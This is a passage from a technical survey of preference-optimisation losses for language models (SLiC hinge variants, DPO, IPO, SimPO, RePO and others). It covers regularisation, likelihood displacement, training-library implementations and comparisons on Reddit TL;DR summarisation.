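Other losses from the classification literature fit the same form. The exponential loss, e⁻ᶻ, comes from AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. The truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − z)², is a smoother version of the hinge. Setting z to βρ in either one gives a new preference loss.

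Tang and colleagues also show that the link to RLHF is not unique to DPO. If one trains a reward model with any of these functions, applied to the difference between two rewards, and then finds the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective, the result is the same as minimising f(βρ) directly. This covers the normalised hinge loss but not the raw one, and it applies to the exact minimum, which real training may not reach.

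#### Why the tail matters

The strength of regularisation depends largely on the tail of f, its behaviour when ρ is large and the model has moved far from the reference model. The slopes of the logistic and exponential losses approach zero but remain negative, so training continues to increase ρ. The hinge and truncated squared losses become flat, so they stop increasing ρ. The squared loss starts to rise, so training reduces ρ.

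Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the three-output example from the IPO paper. At β = 1, the logistic and exponential losses produce a model that always chooses A, while the hinge, squared and truncated squared losses keep it closer to the uniform reference model. Calculating the exact solution for the squared loss gives A, B and C probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%. The normalised hinge loss reaches zero when neighbouring outputs are one unit of log-likelihood apart, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising β to 5 reduces A's share under the squared loss to 38%, but under the logistic loss A still gets 100%.

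The difference is smaller in practice. The slope of the logistic loss falls from 0.5 at βρ = 0 to less than 0.01 at βρ = 5, so a short training run may never push βρ much higher. Tang and colleagues also note that real preferences are almost never certain, and they expect DPO to behave reasonably well in such cases. But their theory implies that the same β regularises DPO less than it does SLiC or IPO, so DPO needs a higher β to stay equally close to the reference model.

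#### Where the Taylor argument fails

A second argument concerns the start of training, when ρ is close to zero. A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by using its slope and curvature there:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ²

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term lowers the loss as ρ increases. If the curvature f″(0) is positive, the last term penalises any movement away from the reference model. Together, these two terms are equivalent to a squared loss with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. For DPO, this ratio is ½, so early in training DPO with β = 0.1 behaves like a squared loss with a target of 20 for ρ.

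This reasoning does not work for the hinge loss, which is a straight line up to the margin at z = 1. Its curvature at z = 0 is therefore zero, and the penalty term vanishes. Minimising the approximation would increase ρ forever. All of the hinge's regularisation comes from the bend at the margin, which the expansion at zero does not capture. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply directly to SLiC for this reason.

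#### Drift on fixed data and KL divergence

Tang and colleagues show that a penalty on ρ² has a gradient in the same direction as the KL penalty in RLHF if the pairs come from the model being trained. With a fixed dataset, the pairs come from other models or from an earlier version of the same one. The penalty then applies only to the outputs in those pairs, so it may not be a substitute for the KL penalty.

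In the earlier example, a model moves half its probability to a nonsensical text. The preferred and rejected summaries in each pair become less probable by the same factor, so ρ and the normalised hinge, DPO and IPO losses do not change for any pair, but the KL divergence from the SFT model becomes very large.

Even for outputs in the dataset, these losses control only relative probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO limit how far the ratio of two outputs' probabilities can move from its reference value, but do not keep either probability close to its reference value. Lowering both log-likelihoods by 10 has no effect on any of the four losses. In SLiC-HF, the supervised term would increase if the target summary also became less likely.

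In training runs on summarisation, Tang and colleagues found that the squared penalty and the KL divergence moved together while the model was close to the reference model, but less reliably when it was further away. A loss that regularises strongly in theory can therefore still allow a large KL divergence when the training data is fixed.

### The four losses compared

The table omits SLiC-HF's supervised term, and "lead" means log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x).

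| Loss | Formula | Reference model | Past the margin or target | Assumption about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hinge (SLiC-HF) | max(0, δ − lead) | No | No further push | No probability model; learns only which output should rank higher |
| Normalised hinge (often called SLiC) | max(0, 1 − γρ) | Yes | No further push | Same as the raw hinge |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−βρ)) | Yes | No margin; the push weakens but never stops | Bradley-Terry model |
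| Squared (IPO) | (ρ − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | Pulls ρ back to the target | No Bradley-Terry model; uses the probability of winning directly |

All four losses assign each output a single number, either its log-likelihood or its log-ratio, and compare those numbers, so none can fully represent cyclic preferences. IPO's objective is still well defined in that case because it scores each output by its average win rate.

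The reference model adds less compute and memory than the table may suggest. Its log-likelihoods for a fixed set of pairs never change, so a training program can compute them once, store them and remove the model from memory.

### Converting δ, β, γ and τ

Papers use the same Greek letters for different quantities. The table shows what a setting of 0.1 means in each case.

| Source | Loss | Parameter | Effect of a value of 0.1 |
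|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2022 | Raw hinge | β | The lead must reach 0.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Raw hinge | δ | The lead must reach 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw hinge | γ | The lead must reach 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | Normalised hinge | γ | ρ must reach 10 |
| Calandriello and colleagues | Normalised hinge | τ | ρ must reach 10 |
| Tang and colleagues | Normalised hinge | β | ρ must reach 10 |
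| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | Squared | τ | The target for ρ is 5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Squared | β | The target for ρ is 10 |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Logistic | β | No target; ρ = 10 predicts a 73% preference |

For the hinge losses, δ = 1/γ. For the squared loss, the β used by Tang and colleagues is twice the τ in the IPO paper, so copying a value from one to the other changes the target by a factor of two. Setting β to 10 gives a margin of 10 in the 2022 SLiC paper but a margin of 0.1 in the formula used by Tang and colleagues.

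Liu and colleagues use β and γ for separate purposes. β is the strength of the KL penalty in the model they aim to sample from, and γ is the scale inside the loss. They usually set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.05. DPO uses one number for both, so DPO's β corresponds to their γ in the loss.

Changing from δ to γ also changes the size of the loss:

max(0, 1 − γ × lead) = γ × max(0, 1/γ − lead)

With γ = 0.05, the gradient of the hinge term is one twentieth as large as with δ = 20, so λ must also be divided by 20 to keep the same balance with a supervised term. Keeping λ at 0.1, for example, would make the supervised term 20 times as strong relative to the hinge.

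No single change to the margin γ converts the raw hinge loss into the normalised one, because the equivalent margin differs from pair to pair. It depends on how much higher the reference model's log-probability is for the preferred summary than for the rejected one. An experiment that gives both losses the same γ therefore compares different margins as well as different formulas.

### The hinge option in training libraries

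Most people who train with a hinge loss today use an existing library, and these libraries mostly implement the normalised version. TRL, a widely used open-source library, offers `loss_type="hinge"` in its DPO code. Hugging Face's manual page, *DPO Trainer*, describes this option as "a hinge loss on the normalized likelihood from the SLiC paper", which is misleading because the normalisation came from Liu and colleagues. The page also gives β as the reciprocal of the margin. Users can combine several losses with chosen weights, including a supervised loss on the preferred output, but adding that loss does not remove the reference model.

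A later edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same loss to show how to write a custom trainer, again with log-probabilities from a reference model. Anyone following older instructions should check whether their version of TRL still has the built-in option.

TRL has also offered a "hinge" setting for Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. A late-2024 edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* again describes the likelihood as normalised. But CPO has no reference model to normalise by, so this setting should amount to the raw hinge loss.

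In torchtune, a PyTorch library, the normalised hinge loss is called `RSOLoss`, after the rejection sampling method of Liu and colleagues. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*, it computes max(0, 1 − γρ) with a default γ of 0.1, which is a margin of 10. The class implements only the loss, not the rejection sampling that gave the method its name.

Other libraries follow TRL closely. ModelScope refers users of its ms-swift library to TRL's list of losses. Cerebras based its DPO code on TRL's and includes a hinge option. Its `reference_free` switch assumes a reference model that gives all responses equal probability, so ρ equals the lead and the normalised hinge loss becomes the raw one.

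Twinkle's *DPO Loss* lists a similar `reference_free` switch and an `sft_weight` setting, which adds a supervised loss on the preferred output. A user should get close to SLiC-HF by choosing the hinge loss, turning on `reference_free`, setting β to 1 for a margin of 1 and using `sft_weight` for λ. The supervised target would still differ from the ones Zhao and colleagues used, and the default β of 0.1 would give a margin of 10.

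## What keeps the likelihoods from drifting: supervised terms, reference models and length normalisation

A pairwise loss controls only the difference between two log-likelihoods. In the earlier pair, the SFT model's log-likelihoods are −42 (preferred) and −40 (rejected). Suppose training moves them to −45 and −47. The preferred summary now leads by 2 and the log-ratio difference is 4, so with margins of 1 the raw and normalised hinge losses are both zero. But the preferred summary is only about a twentieth as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a thousandth. The lost probability must go to other texts, and the loss does not depend on which texts receive it.

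### When preferred outputs become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-likelihood of the preferred outputs in the training data. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

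A short calculation shows when it happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods with respect to the model's weights. While a hinge loss is active, a small step of gradient descent on one pair changes log P(y⁺ | x) in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term comes from raising the likelihood of the preferred output and the second from lowering that of the rejected one. If ‖g⁺‖² is 4 and the overlap g⁺ · g⁻ is 5, the preferred output loses likelihood at a rate of 1, even though the loss is falling. This can happen only if g⁻ is larger than g⁺ and points in a similar direction.

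A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of its hidden state and that token's vector, then converts the scores to probabilities. To see where the probability can go, suppose a model has three possible one-word answers and "No" is preferred to "Never". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, 1), so training moves the hidden state in that direction, here from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1.5).

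| Answer | Vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 55% | 18% |
| Never | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 4% |
| Yes | (−1, 3) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 12% | 79% |

The lead of "No" over "Never" has grown from 0.5 to 1.5, as intended, but "Yes" has gained most of the probability. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the direction that separates them contains little of what they share. A raw hinge loss with a margin of 1 would stop halfway, with "No" and "Yes" at 42% each, while DPO would keep increasing the lead.

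Training also changes the token vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that training only those vectors on a single pair of one-token answers never lowers the preferred token's probability. The displacement comes from changes in the hidden state.

They reproduced the effect in three real models, training with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results.

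For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. If H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred output and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition with its sign reversed, so a high score means that the preferred output is likely to lose probability. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, taken from two general preference datasets. On UltraFeedback, a set of chat responses, the ranking by score exactly matched the ranking by displacement, and training on low-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

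In a safety-training experiment, the researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most such requests, and labelled refusals as preferred. In more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates instead.

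Their theory partly covers SLiC. It applies to any convex loss on the lead that initially pushes the lead upwards, and they list the raw hinge without its supervised term as one such loss. It doesn't apply to pairs that have already met the margin, because these have no gradient. However, all the training runs used DPO or IPO, and none involved summaries. The theory also describes the direction of change at one moment, not the total change by the end of training. A hinge loss with a small margin may stop before much displacement builds up, while a margin of 20 leaves more room for it.

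### Why the rejected output falls faster

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe the same drift in three parts. The rejected output's likelihood drops sharply, the loss stops improving the preferred output and only suppresses the rejected one, and probability spreads to outputs that appear in no pair. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, DPO at first made the preferred responses more likely, but later their likelihood also fell and responses outside the training pairs became more likely.

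Their explanation starts from the derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to the two probabilities. The ratio of these derivatives is

(∂L / ∂P(y⁻)) / (∂L / ∂P(y⁺)) = −P(y⁺) / P(y⁻)

If the preferred output is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the derivative for the rejected output is ten times as large as the derivative for the preferred one. As P(y⁻) approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected output grows without limit (for β below 1) and the derivative for the preferred output shrinks to zero.

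This argument depends on measuring change in probabilities rather than log-probabilities. DPO's derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients are balanced, but they take those gradients with respect to the reward model's scores, which correspond to DPO's log-ratios. They also find that DPO's two gradients are similar in scale for individual tokens. The drift they observed is real, but their first property is therefore a weaker explanation for it than the overlap between gradients.

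Yan and colleagues also differentiate SLiC's loss with respect to probability. They use the raw hinge plus a supervised term of weight η on the preferred output. Before the margin is reached, the derivatives are −(1 + η)/P(y⁺) for the preferred output and 1/P(y⁻) for the rejected one, so the rejected output again has the larger derivative in magnitude if it is much less probable. Past the margin, the derivatives are −η/P(y⁺) and 0. SLiC therefore stops pushing the rejected output down at the margin but keeps pushing the preferred one up, and DPO does neither. Yan and colleagues conclude that SLiC, IPO and SimPO all reduce the problem.

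Their test on mathematics problems shows little benefit from this. A 33-billion-parameter model trained using SLiC, with a margin of 5 and η of 0.1, got full marks on 29.3% of 2,000 competition problems, compared with 29.9% for DPO, 30.0% for IPO and 25.7% before preference training. Differences of less than a point are within sampling error. DPO did better than both SLiC and IPO at writing Chinese poems in strict forms.

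Another of their experiments shows that a falling likelihood does not always mean a worse model. They trained the 33-billion-parameter model with DPO on solutions from different sources and recorded the average log-likelihood per token before and after. The last column gives the share of answers that received full marks on two sets of mathematics problems. This share was 44.5% before DPO.

| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | Preferred: before → after | Rejected: before → after | Full marks |
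|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% |
| From the dataset | Model's own | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Another model's | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% |
| From the dataset | Another model's | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% |

The preferred solutions lost likelihood only when the model had written both solutions, and that run gave the best results. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Two solutions by one model are probably more alike than solutions by different authors, so the drop is consistent with the theory of Razin and colleagues. It was also slight and evidently harmless. Sampled-and-ranked pairs for summarisation resemble this case, since one SFT model writes both summaries of the same post.

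### Adding a supervised term

The most direct remedy is to add −λ log P(y⁺ | x) to the loss. While a hinge is active, the rate of change of the preferred output's log-likelihood becomes

(1 + λ)‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

In the example with values of 4 and 5, a λ of 0.1 reduces the decline from 1 to 0.6, and a λ above 0.25 turns it into an increase. Once the margin is met, the supervised term can only raise the preferred output's likelihood.

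Several methods combine a ranking term with a supervised one. RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) is another method from 2023. It collects several outputs for a prompt from different sources, scores them with a reward model or human raters, and applies a hinge loss with no margin, so the better output only has to be more likely than the worse one. CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds the supervised term. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) merges fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. In the table, M is the per-token lead:

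M = log P(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log P(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|

where |y| is the number of tokens in y.

| Method | Ranking term for one pair | Target of the supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − lead) | Human-written summary or best-ranked sample |
| RRHF | max(0, −M) | Highest-scoring output |
| CPO | −log σ(β × lead) | Preferred output |
| ORPO | −log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻)) | Preferred output |

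ORPO's odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities. A mean of 0.7 gives odds of 2.3. Razin and colleagues do not settle whether displacement occurs with ORPO, because its loss does not fit the form they analysed.

The supervised term's effect on the preferred output depends on its target. If the target is some other text, the effect is λ times the inner product of the two texts' gradients, which could be much smaller than λ‖g⁺‖². When SLiC-HF uses the Reddit poster's own summary as the target, it therefore protects that summary's likelihood directly and the preferred summary's only indirectly.

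In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term to DPO helped to offset the effect of bad pairs and prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering out the bad pairs raised refusal rates further, but it meant discarding 95% of the data, and keeping much more than 15% caused refusals to drop again.

### Reference models and absolute targets

A reference model does not by itself prevent the likelihoods from drifting. In DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge, a fall in likelihood shared by both outputs cancels out, and all of DPO's failures described above occurred with a reference model in the loss.

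Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, use the reference model differently, by giving each output its own target. Let a and b be the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs, so that ρ = a − b. Their loss is

L = −log σ(ρ) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.5, training pulls the preferred output's log-likelihood to one point above its reference value and the rejected output's to one point below. The "Cal" stands for calibrated, which has yet another meaning here, namely that the log-ratios match the scale of the true rewards. Those rewards are usually unknown, so Xiao and colleagues assume ½ for every preferred output and −½ for every rejected one.

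Some algebra separates what the two squared terms do:

(a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))² = ½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(a + b)²

The first term on the right is a squared loss on the log-ratio difference, like IPO's. The second term penalises any shared movement, which the pairwise losses ignore. For the pair that drifted from −42 and −40 to −45 and −47, a is −3 and b is −7. With β = 0.5, the first term is 2 and the second is 50, so almost all the penalty comes from the drift.

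Xiao and colleagues tested this on the Reddit TL;DR data, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4 as the judge. The likelihoods of the preferred summaries fell below their reference values during DPO training, so displacement does occur in summarisation. With Cal-DPO, they rose. The table gives each method's win rate against summaries from the SFT model and against the preferred summaries in the dataset. "SLiC" in this study is the normalised hinge. DPOP is DPO with an added penalty that applies only if the preferred output's likelihood falls below its reference value.

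| Method | Against SFT model | Against preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised hinge | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 71.2% | 57.6% |
| IPO | 72.2% | 56.5% |
| DPO with supervised term | 69.4% | 55.3% |
| DPOP | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| CPO | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6% | 59.4% |

Adding a supervised term to DPO made the results about two points worse, and it also made them worse on a dialogue dataset. This is the cleanest test of the term here. CPO did better than DPO, but it also removes the reference model, so its result does not isolate the effect of the supervised term. Cal-DPO leads CPO by only half a point against the preferred summaries, and one judge supplied all the scores.

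DPO's summaries beat the SFT model's 71% of the time even though the preferred summaries had become less likely. Most posts have many good summaries, so a model can shift probability from one good summary to another. The preferred summary in a direct pair was also only the better of two, and both may have been poor, so a model that has learned to write better ones may well give it less probability.

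Likelihood drift does more harm in mathematics, because most other answers are wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. The normalised hinge, which has no absolute target, reached 33.7%, so avoiding DPO's decline does not require such a target. On ARC, a set of school science questions, DPO instead raised accuracy from 58.3% to 61.3%, while the normalised hinge lowered it to 55.4%.

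Xiao and colleagues also added the two squared terms to the normalised hinge and to IPO. Both improved, but this test used dialogue rather than summaries.

### Length normalisation

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) replaces the reference model with division by length:

L = −log σ(β(M − γ))

The pair's weight falls below one half only when the per-token lead M exceeds a margin γ. Many papers subtract the margin after multiplying by β, so γ = 0.3 with β = 10 in this formula is a margin of 3 in theirs.

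Suppose the preferred summary has 40 tokens and a log-likelihood of −42, and the rejected one has 32 tokens and a log-likelihood of −40. The preferred summary's raw lead is −2, but the log-likelihoods per token are −1.05 and −1.25, so M is 0.2. The model already ranks this pair correctly by the measure SimPO uses, but not by the one the raw hinge uses. Length normalisation therefore addresses the raw hinge's possible bias towards pairs in which people preferred the longer summary, without needing a reference model.

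It does not stop the drift. If the pair's log-probabilities fall to −45 and −47, M rises to 0.34 and the loss falls, even though both summaries have become less likely. Yan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their derivatives, subject to the same caveat about probabilities and log-probabilities as their analysis of DPO.

Division by length does change the balance between the two outputs, however. The preferred output's rate of change is now proportional to

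‖g⁺‖² / |y⁺| − g⁺ · g⁻ / |y⁻|

Length normalisation gives a long rejected output a smaller weight, which reduces its effect on the preferred output. This may help with the pairs most prone to displacement, because their rejected output is often the longer one. When the preferred output is longer, as it is slightly more often in the TL;DR data, it gets the smaller weight instead.

### RePO's return to the hinge

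Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, keep SimPO's per-token lead but replace its logistic loss with a hinge:

L = max(0, γ − M)

RePO (ReLU-based Preference Optimization) is named after the ReLU function, max(0, z). It has no reference model or supervised term, and its only setting is the margin γ, which is between 0 and 1. When γ = 0, its loss is RRHF's ranking term.

RePO is a limiting case of SimPO. SimPO's gradient weights each pair by βσ(β(γ − M)). As β grows, the sigmoid approaches 1 for pairs with M below γ and 0 for pairs with M above it, as the table shows for γ = 0.4.

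| Loss | Weight at M = 0.3 | Weight at M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| SimPO, β = 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| SimPO, β = 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RePO | 1 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues state that SimPO's full gradient converges to RePO's as β increases. Strictly, only the gradient divided by β converges, because the full gradient contains a factor of β and so grows without limit. They ignore this factor because the Adam optimiser rescales gradients.

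The relation to SLiC is just as close. If both outputs have n tokens, M is the lead divided by n, and

max(0, γ − M) = (1/n) × max(0, nγ − lead)

When both summaries have n tokens, RePO is the raw hinge with a margin of nγ and a smaller gradient. For two 40-token summaries, RePO's usual γ of 0.5 equals a raw margin of 20, which Liu and colleagues used in their work on rejection sampling. SLiC-HF's margin of 1 corresponds to a γ of 0.025. If the lengths differ, no single margin converts one loss into the other.

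Wu and colleagues describe RePO as SimPO without β and as SLiC-HF without λ. The second description leaves out that RePO divides log-likelihoods by length, while SLiC-HF does not. RePO's loss is essentially BRIO's ranking loss for one pair, without the cross-entropy term.

#### Results on chat benchmarks

Wu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on the datasets used for SimPO and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses a language model as the judge and corrects the score for length. RePO's win rates were 51.1% and 66.6%, about the same as SimPO's with a large β. SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10, but the gains levelled off as β approached 10. At β = 10 the two losses still treat pairs near the margin quite differently, so the similar results suggest that the exact shape of the loss near the margin matters little.

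This comparison changes only the loss function's shape, since both methods use the per-token lead. It does not show how much of RePO's performance comes from length normalisation, or how well either method would work on summaries, where lengths vary less than in chat.

The margin, γ, mattered more. As γ increased, the average per-token lead on the training pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Even so, a fixed γ of 0.5 gave results comparable to SimPO's on three models. With a suitable margin, the share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400, so each update late in training needed only about half the data.

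RePO gives every pair below the margin the same weight. A variant, RePO++, uses SimPO's logistic weights for those pairs, so the worst-ranked ones get more weight. It still ignores pairs past the margin.

Wu and colleagues also suggest monitoring the average per-token lead instead of KL divergence, because it requires no reference model. It could show when training has separated the pairs too far. But it is another difference, so it would not change if both outputs in every pair lost the same amount of log-likelihood per token. Anyone who relies on it should also record the preferred outputs' own log-likelihoods, which the computation produces anyway.

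### Margins that vary by pair

SLiC-HF, SimPO and RePO use the same margin for every pair. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that this wastes effort on some pairs and neglects others. They write DPO, SimPO and related losses in a common form, in which training adjusts each pair's score relative to a margin, pushing strongly when the score is below the margin and weakly when it is above.

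For DPO, the margin is β times the reference model's log-likelihood for the preferred output minus its log-likelihood for the rejected one. With this margin, the training signal can weaken while the model still ranks a pair wrongly, which Deng and colleagues call underfitting, or stay strong on a pair that the model ranked correctly from the start, which they call overfitting.

SimPO's fixed positive margin avoids the underfitting because a wrongly ranked pair always falls short of it. The loss still pushes strongly on pairs that the model ranks correctly by less than the margin. The same reasoning applies to the raw hinge.

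AMaPO (Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization) gives each pair its own margin and recomputes it as the model changes. The margin is large for pairs the model ranks badly wrong and zero for those it ranks correctly. Deng and colleagues standardise the margins and then apply an exponential, which increases the contrast between pairs. They report that the model more often gives the preferred output the higher likelihood (better ranking accuracy) and does better on instruction following and reasoning. They do not base these claims on summarisation.

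The case for such margins depends on accurate labels. If a rater chose the worse summary by mistake, a good model will disagree with the label, and AMaPO will give that pair the most weight. Labellers in OpenAI's summarisation study often disagreed, so many pairs are probably mislabelled. The raw hinge limits the effect of these errors by giving every active pair the same weight.

The margin loss in the 2022 SLiC experiments also used a margin that varied by pair, and it did slightly worse on average than a loss with a fixed margin. AMaPO's margins depend on the model's current errors, so this result isn't direct evidence against them, but it is a reason to test them on summaries before assuming they help.

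More recent work on hinge losses has returned to explicit anchors. SLIME, a 2026 method by Afanasyev and Iov, uses a supervised term and a penalty on improbable tokens to limit how far the likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected outputs fall. Neither SimPO nor RePO does this.

### When the supervised term can be left out

The evidence on supervised terms is mixed. A supervised term prevented the collapse in refusals, and in BRIO, a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries. But Liu and colleagues found that the term had almost no effect on win rate when they trained the raw hinge on sampled-and-ranked pairs from the TL;DR data, whether the prompted judge or the ranker measured it.

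These findings are compatible for two reasons. First, refusing and complying are opposites, so probability that leaves a refusal can easily go to a harmful answer, whereas probability that leaves a good summary can go to another good one. Second, Liu and colleagues measured win rates rather than likelihoods, and a win rate can rise while the preferred summaries become less likely, as happened with DPO on the same dataset.

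Their choice of checkpoints may also have hidden some harm from training without a supervised term. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the ranker, so if this training eventually damaged the model, they would have picked a checkpoint from before the damage. Their result shows that the best model from a run does not need the term, but it is weaker evidence about how long one can safely train without it.

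The studies also differ in their losses and in the targets of their supervised terms. Razin and colleagues used DPO, whose gradient never reaches zero, with a supervised term on the preferred response. Liu and colleagues used a hinge loss, whose gradient is zero once the margin is met, with a supervised term on the human-written summary. That summary may have little overlap with the samples in the pairs. If so, the supervised term does little to keep the preferred sample's likelihood from falling, but it also interferes little with the ranking.

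Leaving out the supervised term therefore seems reasonable for summarisation with sampled pairs, a hinge loss and a ranker to select the checkpoint. The choice is less clear for direct pairs, because the model may rarely write anything like them and there may be no ranker for deciding when to stop training. Liu and colleagues did not vary the term's weight on such pairs. In the original SLiC-HF experiments, summaries kept growing longer on direct pairs even with a supervised term in the loss, so the term is not a complete safeguard there.

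## Comparisons on fixed preference data

Most studies that compare SLiC with other losses use offline training, in which the preference pairs are fixed before preference training starts. Pairs that are sampled from the SFT model and then ranked also count as fixed, because they don't come from the model being trained. Nearly all the summarisation results use the Reddit TL;DR data.

### DPO's first test on summaries

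Rafailov and colleagues included TL;DR among the tests in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the posters' own summaries, then trained it with DPO on OpenAI's human comparisons. They mainly compared DPO with PPO, starting from the same SFT model. They also tried fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone, and a best-of-128 method, which samples that many summaries and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. They did not test SLiC, so we can't tell from this experiment whether DPO is better or worse than SLiC-HF.

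GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the reference summaries at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won about 57%, its best result. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate fell to about the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-128's. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries gave little improvement over the SFT model.

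DPO's lead at temperature 0 is small, and a user who wants one good summary per post can use that temperature. DPO's steadiness across temperatures matters more when a user wants several different summaries. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better still.

The choice of prompt for GPT-4 affected the result. When the researchers used a simple prompt to ask which summary better covered the important points of the post, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. The researchers therefore wrote a second prompt to ask for concision as well, and used it for their main results. They checked both prompts against human judges. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against PPO at temperature 0.

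| Model and temperature | Human judges | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT model, 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, 1.0 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 rated DPO slightly below PPO, whereas the human judges preferred DPO. With the concise prompt, its judgments matched human judgments in 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). The human judges chose the SFT model over PPO 43% of the time, so this PPO model was only a modest improvement on supervised fine-tuning and a fairly weak baseline for DPO.

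Finally, the researchers tested the trained models on CNN/DailyMail news articles, with no further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference highlights 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25. The figures for PPO were 26% and 23%. DPO still did better than PPO on a new kind of text, even though PPO had trained on extra Reddit posts.

These win rates are not comparable with the 80% to 90% that SLiC-HF achieved on the same posts, because the summarisers were different and SLiC-HF's judge was a ranker trained on the same human comparisons as its summariser.

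### Three losses and three sources of pairs

The fullest direct test came later in 2023 from Liu and colleagues, in their work on rejection sampling. Several of them had also worked on SLiC-HF. They trained the same 770-million-parameter T5 model with three losses: DPO's logistic loss, the raw hinge and the normalised hinge. They combined each loss with three sources of pairs, which gave nine settings:

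- Direct pairs, from OpenAI's human comparisons.
- Pairs sampled from the SFT model, with labels from an 11-billion-parameter ranker.
- Pairs chosen by rejection sampling, with labels from the same ranker.

#### How the rejection sampling works

Liu and colleagues wanted pairs that resemble what an ideal model would write. DPO's derivation gives a formula for that model: it multiplies each summary's probability under the SFT model by exp(r / β), where r is the reward, and rescales. If one samples summaries from the SFT model and keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(r / β), the ones that remain follow the ideal model's distribution. In practice, the procedure for each post is:

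1. Sample 64 summaries from the SFT model.
2. Use the ranker to compare each one with a baseline summary, and convert the result to a reward r.
3. Find the highest reward among the remaining candidates, r_max.
4. Keep each remaining candidate with probability exp((r − r_max) / β).
5. Set aside the candidates kept so far and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are eight.

The ranker then labels four pairs made from these eight summaries.

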